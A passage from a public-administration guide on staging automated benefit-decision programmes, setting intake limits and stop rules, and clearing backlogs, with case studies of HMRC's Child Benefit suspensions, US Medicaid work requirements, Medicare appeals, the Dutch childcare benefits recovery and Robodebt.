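|---|---|---|
| The method is lawful | Written advice on how the software reaches its decisions, including any advice against it | A statement that no new law is necessary |
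| The costing is sound | Sources and reasoning for savings, debts and staff costs, tested by the finance ministry | A total for expected savings |
| The pilot is complete | Results with the same letters and support, after the last appeals have ended | Appeals from the first month |
| The decisions are accurate | Error rate in a random sample that includes people who never replied | The overturn rate |
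| The workload is known | Hours per notice at each stage, with low, central and high appeal rates | Last year's workload |
| Enough officers are ready | Number who have finished training, by skill, and a use rate of 85 per cent or less | A recruitment plan |
| Reviewers can change the result | Written authority, and a demonstration in the live software | A statement that a person checks every case |
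| Reviews are thorough | Time per case and the share of planted errors caught | A low override rate |
| People are safe while they wait | A review deadline, and rules on payments and debt collection that contractors have tested | A leaflet on how to appeal |
| Other bodies can cope | A workload estimate signed by the tribunal, the legal aid authority and their funders | A letter informing them |
| Outsiders can check the system | An auditor's access to rules, case records and tribunal rulings | An internal assurance report |
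| Someone can stop it | A weekly limit on notices, conditions for halting and the name of the official responsible | A promise to monitor |

Suppose the agency in the worked example has 424 trained officers, is recruiting 56 more and asks to send 10,000 notices a week. The central forecast is that this volume will require 480 officers, so the agency fails the sixth item. The approver can allow about 8,800 notices a week for now and consider the rest when the recruits finish training. The approver should record that figure and the forecasts behind it on the signed page, so that an auditor can later compare them with what happened.

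## Expanding in stages with intake limits and stop rules

An agency with permission to send 8,800 notices a week shouldn't send that many in the first week. Its forecasts of staff time, errors and appeals come from a pilot, and any of them may be wrong. If it starts small and raises the volume in steps, a mistake reaches hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands before someone notices it.

### Calculating the intake limit

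An intake limit is a cap on new notices per week, set from review capacity. Setting the staff use rate from the earlier calculation at its target and solving for the number of notices gives:

*intake limit = officers × productive hours × target use rate ÷ hours per notice*

If 100 officers each have 25 productive hours a week and the target is to use 85 per cent of them, planned capacity is 2,125 hours a week. At 0.9 hours of work per notice, the intake limit is about 2,360 notices a week. If each notice turns out to create 1.2 hours of work, the limit falls to about 1,770.

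At first the limit will look too strict. In the worked example, each notice takes 0.6 hours of calls and human reviews, then another 0.3 hours of appeals work ten to thirty weeks later. For the first ten weeks at 2,360 notices a week, officers are busy only 57 per cent of the time. A manager who tried to fill their spare time might divide 2,125 hours by 0.6 and send about 3,540 notices a week, but the use rate would reach 128 per cent once the appeals arrived.

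The agency should also calculate a limit for each skill and apply the lowest. Internal reviews take 0.2 hours per notice. If only ten of the 100 officers can do them, the limit is about 1,060 notices a week, even if other officers have spare time.

### Raising the volume in steps

The first group should be a random sample of all the cases the agency plans to reach. Robodebt's early stages used the riskiest cases, so managers learned little about the rest. If the letters, software or type of staff change later, the agency should go back to the first stage.

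| Stage | Notices a week | Officers, fully occupied | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 18 | Reviewers have decided the first group's internal reviews, and a random sample confirms the expected error rate |
| 2 | 1,000 | 36 | The tribunal has decided the first group's appeals, and hours per notice are no higher than planned |
| 3 | 2,000 | 72 | The same measures hold for the second-stage notices |
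| Limit | 2,360 | 85 | More trained officers, or fewer hours per notice |

Suppose the first group is the 2,000 notices sent in the first four weeks. Internal reviews begin ten weeks after a notice and take up to seven weeks, so the agency can't judge the first stage until week 21. Tribunal results take longer. The agency could ask the tribunal to hear the first group's appeals early, but other people would then wait longer.

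Volume should at most double at each step. If the agency has underestimated the work by a third, doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 notices raises the use of its review capacity to 96 per cent. That leaves little spare capacity, but the backlog doesn't yet grow without limit.

### Britain's Child Benefit suspensions

HMRC, the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people who claim for a newborn don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after a family has moved abroad. HMRC compared its records with Home Office travel data to find these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of this comparison.

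The travel data came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure. These details can include people who booked a flight and never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll system for signs that these people still worked in the UK, and dropped 527. Other checks removed 79 more. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

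It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks, and judged the pilot a success. But the other 1,411 people, 39 per cent, were eligible and lost their payments while they proved it. The pilot had already shown that suspending payments first would hurt many families, even with careful staff.

#### What changed at expansion

HMRC planned to use experienced compliance staff for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Because the payroll check needed judgement, a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff decided in May 2025 to move the check to the end of the process. In November a minister gave Parliament a different reason, saying that officials had left the check out "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament (2025)).

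The same workshop approved a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, and nobody tested it. In a third change, made by accident, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC realised this only after the rollout had begun. Some of the absences the search found had ended before the child in the claim was born.

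HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, which would have made a good first stage. But in mid-September, when it had closed only about one in eight of them, it began to multiply the number it opened each week.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
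| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October, but it still opened 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October and stopped only at the end of the month. If it had stopped after the week of 29 September, when calls nearly tripled, about 14,000 fewer families would have lost their payments. However, HMRC had expected more calls as it sent more letters, and it had not decided in advance how many would be too many.

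Some of the clearest mistakes were in Northern Ireland, where people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. Other families had cancelled their trips, including one whose child had a seizure before departure, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

#### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 8,829 were eligible and cleared another 5,327 through a simplified payroll check. Together, these two groups made up 14,156 claimants, or 59 per cent of those suspended. HMRC had found 9,010 ineligible, and the remaining cases were still open.

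Other published totals differ. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out those the payroll check cleared. In January, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) put restored payments at almost three quarters of the total. Some of those restorations may have been provisional, because HMRC decided most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

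Even the final figures could be too high or too low. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may never have left.

The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had run the simplified version first, 5,327 families would have kept their payments, but the other 8,829 would still have lost theirs and would have made up nearly half of all the people suspended. HMRC could have protected them only by asking its questions before it stopped the money.

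#### Corrections and official reviews

In late October and November, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do the payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. It had finished 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. It could not say how long, on average, people had waited for their money.

HMRC's internal auditors reported in December that no single official had been responsible for the project, and that staff had made major decisions without a formal risk assessment. The National Audit Office reached similar conclusions in June 2026. It recommended that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't staff a project as planned.

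The second rollout began in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which HMRC raised to 100 in the second half of April. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. Staff check payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. A separate team checked every case at the start, and staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC said it would raise the limit only as the results of these checks and calls allowed. This is close to the procedure above, though the auditors don't say whether HMRC based the limit on staff hours.

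### Stop rules and their thresholds

A stop rule means that people under pressure to continue don't decide whether to halt. The thresholds below are for the agency with 100 officers, which each week sends 2,360 notices and receives about 118 requests for internal review. They apply if the agency promises to complete each review within 49 days.

| Measure | Stop new notices when |
|---|---|
| Oldest waiting case | Any internal review reaches 35 days without a decision, unless the person asked for more time |
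| Abandoned calls | More than 10 per cent of callers in a week hang up or hear an engaged tone |
| Overturn rate | The week's rate is more than 10 points above or below the first group's |
| Missed deadlines | More than 2 per cent of the week's reviews finish late |

The 35-day rule leaves two weeks to decide the oldest case, so an agency whose ordinary reviews already take two weeks has no room to expand.

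The 10 per cent threshold for callers who hang up is based on American figures from 2023, when states resumed Medicaid renewals after the pandemic. The Associated Press' *Feds raise concerns about long call center wait times* reports that federal officials warned 16 states about their call centres, where callers waited 25 minutes on average and 29 per cent hung up. In the other states the average wait was under 3 minutes and fewer than 6 per cent hung up. The 10 per cent threshold is a little above what most states managed and far below the level that drew warnings.

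The overturn rate needs an upper and a lower limit, because a rise may mean that decisions have got worse and a fall may mean that reviewers have begun to hurry. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the rate in a week of 118 reviews will differ from it by more than 10 points about once or twice a year by chance alone. Each of these false alarms would mean pausing for only a few days to read the files, which is acceptable.

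A 2 per cent limit on missed deadlines, applied to 118 reviews, stops intake at the third late case. Someone can read three files in a morning and find out whether they share a cause. With a threshold of zero, one lost document could halt the programme.

All four thresholds have to leave a margin for appeals still to come from notices already sent. After thirty weeks at 2,360 notices a week, those appeals would occupy all 100 officers for nearly five weeks. An official other than the programme's manager should restart intake and record what went wrong and what has changed.

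#### Why averages and complaints warn late

Suppose 200 people have waited twelve weeks and 1,800 new cases have waited one week. The average age of a case is 2.1 weeks, and it falls further each time the agency sends more notices, even though the oldest cases have still waited twelve weeks. HMRC saw the same effect when it began to scale up in the week of 15 September. The number of calls per 100 active enquiries halved because most of the people under enquiry had only just received a letter or were still waiting for one.

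Complaints arrive even later, because people first have to wait, decide that something has gone wrong and find time to write. A parent busy collecting bank statements and school letters may put off complaining. HMRC also counted complaints for Child Benefit as a whole, so a problem affecting one family in several hundred was easy to miss. The total didn't rise while HMRC was suspending thousands of payments a week. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people and handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for every suspended claim.

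### Medicaid's fixed start date

Some agencies can't hold their volume steady until appeals of earlier decisions have come in, because the law sets their deadline. In July 2025, the US Congress required many adults on Medicaid to prove that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The rule applies from 1 January 2027 in 43 states and Washington, DC, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. It covers about 20 million people, though many qualify for an exemption because they are ill or care for a child.

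States will also have to renew these people's coverage twice a year instead of once, which means about 40 million checks a year, or 770,000 a week. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the states, published the detailed rules only in June 2026, in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026).

On 13 November it offered to let states run the checks until 30 June 2027 without refusing or ending anyone's cover for failing them. A state that accepts gets something like a first stage, in which it can count how many people it would have removed and find out why. States had until 11 December to choose. By the end of November about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa had declined and planned to start on 1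 December. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to repeal the requirement.

#### What states have prepared

Federal officials want states to confirm most people's work from payroll and other records. If a state can't, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply, according to The Washington Times (2026). "Automation is the ball game," Harvard researcher Adrianna McIntyre said in Marketplace's *Medicaid work requirements are coming. How are states getting the word out* (2026). A contractor that runs several states' systems told the Los Angeles Times that many states are ready, but some depend on decades-old computer systems.

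Staffing was weak before the new checks began. Many states were already processing applications late and had long telephone queues, according to *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute. In KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*, a woman in Delaware described calls that rang endlessly, went to a voicemail that hung up, or connected to silence.

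The legal rules were also still changing. Shortly before the reprieve, a federal court in Boston ruled on how the requirement applies to people too ill to work. Two senior Democrats warned that settling the matter could take months, according to Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*.

#### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska was the first state to begin, in May 2026. It confirmed about eight in ten people from databases without asking them for anything, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. Of those due for renewal in July and August, 533 people, or 7 per cent, lost their cover. The state found that 43 did not meet the requirement. The other 490 had not supplied enough information, and nobody knows how many still qualified. Nebraska also refused 557 new applicants.

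*Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that the state budgeted $8.2 million for contractors but did not add workers when the work requirement began. Its call centre took more than 101,000 calls in August, 66 per cent more than in May, and the average hold time doubled to 26 minutes, according to Latina Lista's *Nebraska Ran the Medicaid Work Rule Test* (2026). Some callers waited up to two hours. The state has since said it is adding staff to the line.

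The rise comes to about 40,000 calls a month. Judging by the renewal figures, the state asked only about 1,500 people for more information over two months. New applicants and repeat callers account for some of the difference, and other Medicaid business may account for more. Many callers were probably people the databases had already cleared, or would have cleared, who wanted to be sure. A state that plans its call centre around the number of failed automatic checks will have too few people to answer the phones.

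Processing seems to have slowed too. Morgan Henderson, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found about 25 per cent fewer new enrolments than expected, although applications had not fallen as far. He suspects staff need longer for each application because they have more to check.

Nebraska's interim Medicaid director, Jeremy Brunssen, said the results were what the state had expected and that the vast majority of people had got or kept coverage. But the state had checked fewer than a quarter of the people affected, and by mid-November it had released figures only up to August. The figures don't include hearings. States normally have 90 days to finish an appeal, so disputes over the August decisions could still have been open in late November.

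A state that must meet a fixed date can still limit the harm. It can renew everyone the databases confirm, since nobody needs to appeal a renewal. It can let people declare an exemption by ticking a box, as Nebraska does. For everyone else, it can calculate an intake limit for refusals and extend cover when a stop rule applies, if federal rules allow it, as they do until July under the reprieve.

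### What going slowly costs

A staged expansion delays savings and leaves some errors uncorrected for longer. HMRC's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose HMRC had opened 300 enquiries a week for twelve weeks, 600 a week for the next twelve and 1,200 a week for ten. By late March 2026 it would have opened 22,800, nearly as many as it did by rushing and then stopping for four months.

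On that schedule, the average enquiry would have started about twelve weeks later. An average family receives roughly £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, so paying 9,010 ineligible families for another twelve weeks would have cost about £4 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. But if HMRC had found the faults during the first twelve weeks, about 2,100 eligible families would have lost payments instead of 14,156. The estimate assumes that HMRC would have used the extra time to check its results and that it had enough staff for each larger stage.

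Delay can also hurt the people a programme is meant to catch. A family that moved abroad and forgot to tell HMRC would owe almost £500 more after those twelve weeks. A slow start also delays money to people the software finds were underpaid, so an intake limit should apply only to notices that could leave the recipient worse off.

In the first stage, 82 of the 100 officers have no new notices to handle. At $2,000 a week each, they cost the agency $164,000 a week. The agency can use them to train colleagues, check random samples and finish old cases, or it can hire later, as long as recruits complete their training before the next stage.

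The sums are much larger for Medicaid, where supporters expect the work requirement to save $300 billion over ten years. If the savings were spread evenly, a six-month delay could cost up to $15 billion. But some of that money would come from ending coverage for people who still qualify and fail to prove it, as most of those who lost coverage in Arkansas in 2018 did, and that is hard to count as a saving. Nebraska could estimate its own share of such people by tracing a random 100 of the 490 who lost coverage over missing information.

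## Clearing a backlog and repairing wrong decisions

An agency that has fallen far behind should first stop sending notices, because each new one takes staff time away from the people already waiting. It should then suspend debt recovery and restart any payments it has stopped, so that people are harmed less while they wait. Staff can then group the cases by shared fault and decide each group together, which leaves only the unusual ones for individual review. Finally, the agency has to pay refunds and correct every record that a wrong decision changed.

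### Why extra staff clear a backlog slowly

Officers can spend on old cases only the hours that new work leaves free:

*weeks to clear = hours of backlog ÷ (review capacity − hours of new work each week)*

In the worked example, 424 officers supply 10,600 hours a week, and 10,000 new notices use 9,000 of them, leaving 1,600 for the backlog. At that rate, a backlog of 65,000 hours takes about 41 weeks to clear. Adding 42 trained officers, a tenth more, raises the spare time to 2,650 hours a week and cuts the wait to about 25 weeks. Keeping up with new notices takes 360 officers, so an agency with 300 could hire 50 more and its backlog would still grow.

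Stopping new notices helps much more. The agency would still face about 50,000 hours of appeals against notices it had already sent, bringing the total to 115,000 hours, which is less than 11 weeks' work for 424 officers. Finishing would take longer than that because some of the appeals would not arrive for months, but the officers would have time to spare.

Sorting also saves time. Suppose the 65,000 hours cover about 43,000 human reviews, and 70 per cent of them concern debts based on averaged income. If the agency cancels those debts in a single decision, 13,000 reviews remain. The original 424 officers can clear them in about 12 weeks, even if new notices continue. To sort cases this way, the agency needs searchable records of how it reached each decision, including the method, the source of the income data and the version of the software. It should also check a random sample from each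 group to confirm that the cases share the fault.

### The Medicare appeals backlog

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent about seven years reducing a backlog of more than 886,000 Medicare appeals. Hospitals and other providers filed most of them to dispute payment decisions. Some of those decisions came from recovery auditors, private companies that look for improper payments and keep a share of what they recover. As these audits spread, appeals to HHS's administrative law judges rose from about 60,000 in fiscal year 2011 to more than 380,000 in 2013. The judges could decide fewer than 80,000 a year.

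Federal rules give the judges 90 days to decide an appeal (RACmonitor, *News Alert*). The American Hospital Association (AHA) and three hospital organisations sued HHS in 2014 for missing that deadline. Judge James Boasberg ordered HHS to clear the backlog by the end of 2020, but an appeals court told him to decide first whether HHS could lawfully do so. HHS had argued that complying would force it to pay claims regardless of merit. In November 2018 Boasberg ordered HHS to cut a projected backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2021, and to eliminate it by the end of fiscal year 2022 (AHA, 2018).

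| Date | Appeals waiting | Court's next target |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 886,000 | None |
| September 2018 | 417,198 | 345,541 by September 2019 |
| June 2021 | 86,063 | 106,649 by September 2021 |
| December 2021 | 52,641 | None left by September 2022 |
| Final report | Just over 600 | None left |

The figures for 2015 and 2018 come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*, and those for 2021 come from AHA (2021) and AHA (2022). The final reduction was 99.84 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog*.

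Congress had provided money for about 80 more judges, and in 2018 HHS expected them to help it catch up during fiscal year 2022, HealthLeaders reported. The forecast was correct. But more than half of the backlog was already gone by September 2018, when HHS was still planning to hire the judges. HHS removed more than 224,000 appeals in that fiscal year alone, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers.

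Settlements and a fall in new appeals probably explain much of that early progress. Becker's Hospital Review reported that appeals involving recovery auditors fell from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018. In 2014 HHS offered hospitals 68 per cent of the value of disputed bills for short stays if they dropped their appeals. About 2,000 hospitals accepted, settling more than 300,000 claims, and HHS later made similar offers. If each claim was a separate appeal, the judges would have needed almost four years to hear them all.

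By settling, a hospital with unusually strong cases gave up nearly a third of its money, while one with weak cases was paid for bills that a judge might have rejected. Hospitals could refuse the offer and wait for a hearing, but a small one short of cash might not have been able to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

For years the Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded large sums back, sometimes over small mistakes. It used risk-scoring software to choose some of the claims it checked. The government later set up a recovery agency, UHT, and let anyone who thought they had been wronged apply until the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, UHT had received 69,577 applications and found that 43,753 of the applicants (63 per cent) had been wronged, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

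Most applicants went through two checks. A quick check could release €30,000, and a full assessment then examined what had happened in each year. A personal case handler also listened to the parent's account. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, were accepted only after the full assessment.

Parents received damages of 25 per cent of the money they had wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year their problems lasted. The total payment was at least €30,000. About 60 per cent of the recognised parents received this minimum, according to official answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). If these parents had already passed the quick check, the full assessment could explain what had gone wrong but did not increase their payment.

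#### When the assessments caught up

Early applicants waited longest. By April 2021, more than 31,000 people had applied, but UHT had finished only 1,607 assessments. It took until the end of 2025 to finish nearly all the assessments.

In 2023 UHT closed about 14,500 applications, including some that people dropped, but received 9,000 new ones, so the backlog fell by only 5,500. In 2024, after the application deadline, it closed about 22,600 and received fewer than 900, so the backlog fell by 21,700. UHT had become faster, but much of the improvement came from having almost no new applications.

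By then the backlog had shifted to objections, the Dutch form of internal review. UHT closed 5,597 objections in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, but it received 5,713. About 8,700 were still open at the end of the year. UHT also had trouble hiring experienced lawyers. An outside company handled some objections in an eight-month trial, but this did not speed up the work, partly because of computer problems and difficulties handing over cases.

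Dutch agencies can owe people a penalty when a decision is late. By the end of 2025, UHT had paid €59 million in these penalties and had dealt with more than 50,000 notices from people demanding a decision. In June 2026, the country's highest administrative court found that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). A penalty can give an agency a reason to hire reviewers, but it can't make up for a shortage of lawyers, and processing the notices takes staff time.

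#### Claims for larger losses

Some parents had lost a house, a job or their health, and the standard payment did not cover these losses. They could ask a committee to calculate their actual losses. The committee issued about 550 opinions in 2025, while about 9,000 parents were waiting. The government estimated the wait at 15 years (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026).

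It therefore asked these parents to choose between two faster routes that use the same fixed amounts for each kind of loss. In one, parents tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out what they should receive. In the other, MijnHerstel, they enter their losses on a government website. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must provide evidence that the benefits scandal caused the loss, and the result may be lower than the fixed-rate offer.

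The new routes are still short of capacity. The 2025 plan for SGH allowed for 14,000 settlements, but the foundation completed just over 1,300 that year. In September 2026 it was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast as SGH, but four in five parents choose SGH. Planners can't assume people will take the quickest route, especially when the slower one lets them explain what happened to them.

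The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In October it expected to miss that date, and the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, said a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Members of parliament suggested taking the simple cases first. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that thousands of objections were still open and that the budget was approaching €12 billion. About €1.7 billion of this had gone on the assessments and €30,000 payments by the end of 2025, according to a copy of the parliamentary answers on berthub.eu. The budget also has to cover the larger losses, payments to children and former partners, cancelled debts and UHT's staff.

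#### Whether too many parents were compensated

Citing seven people close to the work and internal emails and memos, the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the resulting work delayed help for people who had been wronged.

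Part of the dispute concerns old postal records. UHT could recognise a parent as wronged if the tax authority had stopped the benefit without properly examining the case. One sign of this was missing proof that the authority had written to the parent first. A later audit found the authority's postal database reliable. Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, because the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to repeat the assessments or reclaim any money.

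The figure of 20,000 is therefore uncertain. If it were right, the payments would total at least €600 million, about what three years of delay would cost by Palmen's estimate. Individual assessment did not prevent the dispute, because even a careful case handler can't recover evidence that was never kept. Nor does it prevent large mistakes in single cases. A court found that one family that had received almost €700,000 had not been a victim of bias, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

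### Choosing how to decide many cases

An agency can review every case, reverse a whole group of decisions, estimate the result from a sample, or pay everyone the same amount. These methods differ in how they treat people with unusual cases.

| Method | Best suited to | Someone whose case differs from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual re-decision | Large losses and varied facts | Gets a separate result, but may wait years |
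| Automatic reversal | One fault that undermines nearly every decision | Escapes a valid debt, or gets no payment for an unusually large loss |
| Sampling with extrapolation | One organisation with many similar claims | Gets an average that may not fit |
| Flat payment | Similar losses that are hard to prove | Gets too much for a small loss or too little for a large one |

#### When to reverse the whole group

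For disputed debts, the cost of reversing everyone is the valid debts that the agency gives up. Individual review saves money only if:

*share of debts that are valid × average valid debt > staff hours per case × cost per hour*

Suppose 15 per cent of the debts are valid, the share implied by Michigan's re-review of computer-only fraud findings, and a valid debt averages $1,000. Cancelling them all costs the agency an average of $150 per case. At $80 for each productive hour, a review of an hour and a half costs $120, so checking is slightly cheaper. If officers need six hours to obtain pay records, the review costs $480, and cancelling every debt is much cheaper. The calculation leaves out the harm to people who owe nothing and have to wait for a review.

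A few large debts can distort the average, so the agency could cancel the small ones and review the rest. But it can't confirm debts as a group, because a person who owes nothing is entitled to an individual decision even if everyone else in the group owes money.

#### What a sample can settle

Medicare auditors can check a sample of a hospital's bills and apply the result to all of them. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of 4,000 similar bills and finds an average overpayment of $300, with a standard deviation of $500. The best estimate of the total is $1.2 million. The standard error of the average is $500 ÷ √100, or $50. To allow for chance, the auditor can demand only the lower limit of a one-sided 90 per cent interval:

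*($300 − 1.28 × $50) × 4,000 = about $944,000*

This is reasonably fair because one hospital sent all 4,000 bills, so an overestimate on some can cancel out an underestimate on others. With benefit claimants, an error in one person's favour doesn't compensate another. If a sample shows that 60 per cent of debts are wrong, an agency that cut everyone's debt by 60 per cent would still be charging people who owed nothing. For claimants, the agency should use a sample only to help decide whether to reverse all the decisions in the group or review them case by case.

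#### What a flat payment leaves out

The Dutch payments to children show that an agency can pay quickly when it doesn't have to measure each loss. The children of recognised parents receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on their age in July 2023. By the end of 2025, UHT had paid 115,368 of the 122,715 children it knew about.

Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion article, criticizes fixed sums for making no distinction between a parent trapped for two years and one who lived with uncertainty for sixteen. The full assessment did account for duration, adding €500 for each half-year. But most parents received only the minimum payment, so for many of them the extra years made no difference to the total.

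Letting people claim more than a flat payment can correct the worst results. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that three children could seek damages from the state even though they had already received €8,000, €6,000 and €8,000. Their mother had faced demands and lost benefits totalling more than €200,000, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court considered the family's circumstances exceptional, so other children won't automatically get more. A flat payment works best as a minimum that people receive quickly, if those who lost more can also claim individually. The agency needs enough staff to handle those claims, and the Dutch government underestimated how many it would need.

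### Robodebt's cancelled reviews and refunds

In October 2022 Australia cancelled almost 200,000 open Centrelink reviews at once. About 124,000 people knew they were under review, and another 73,000 had never been told, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report*. Reviewing 197,000 cases at an hour and a half each would have taken 100 officers more than two years. Obtaining payroll records from old employers would have taken even longer.

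The cancellation ended years of uncertainty for people who owed nothing. It also benefited people who had been overpaid, because the government stopped trying to identify them. People who wanted an official finding that they had done nothing wrong did not get one. An agency that closes a group of reviews could offer to decide individual cases on request, if it expects few people to ask.

The government had used a similar group method for refunds. In 2020 it began returning money from debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, without making people apply or prove what they had earned. Centrelink's records already showed which debts used averaging, so it could identify most recipients without the lengthy assessments the Dutch needed. The debt scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

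A class action settlement in 2020 brought the total value to A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was additional compensation, or less than A$300 per person if divided among everyone who had paid. Agreeing on compensation for the ordeal took much longer than returning the money, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Refunds and corrected records

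Reversing a decision doesn't repair much until the person receives the money they are owed and other organisations know about the reversal. Felicity de Somerville told the Australian Associated Press that a debt collector took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 while she was already repaying a Robodebt by instalments. If the agency corrects only its own file, a collector with an old copy can take money again. The agency should send the correction to every contractor, court and creditor that received the original debt, and keep the case open until each one confirms the change.

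Late refunds also create more work. UHT owes interest on most of the payments that followed its full assessments because people waited too long for them. It began paying some of this interest in August 2025, but delays pushed most payments into 2026, so the government lowered the 2025 budget by €60 million. An agency can avoid a separate round of payments by calculating the interest when it issues the refund.

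Compensation may go straight to other creditors if the original decision pushed someone into debt. The Dutch government tried to prevent this by cancelling about €1.06 billion owed to public bodies and paying off €215.8 million in private arrears. But about 1,700 affected parents receive support abroad, where creditors don't have to pause collection and some countries may reduce a parent's benefits because of the compensation.

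Some people will be hard to find. At the end of 2025, UHT had about 360 assessments left, including those of parents it couldn't reach or who had moved without leaving an address. It planned to decide these parents' cases from the records if further attempts to reach them failed. An agency should hold the refund and keep looking for the person through other public records, since people who have moved often because of debt may be among those who need the money most.
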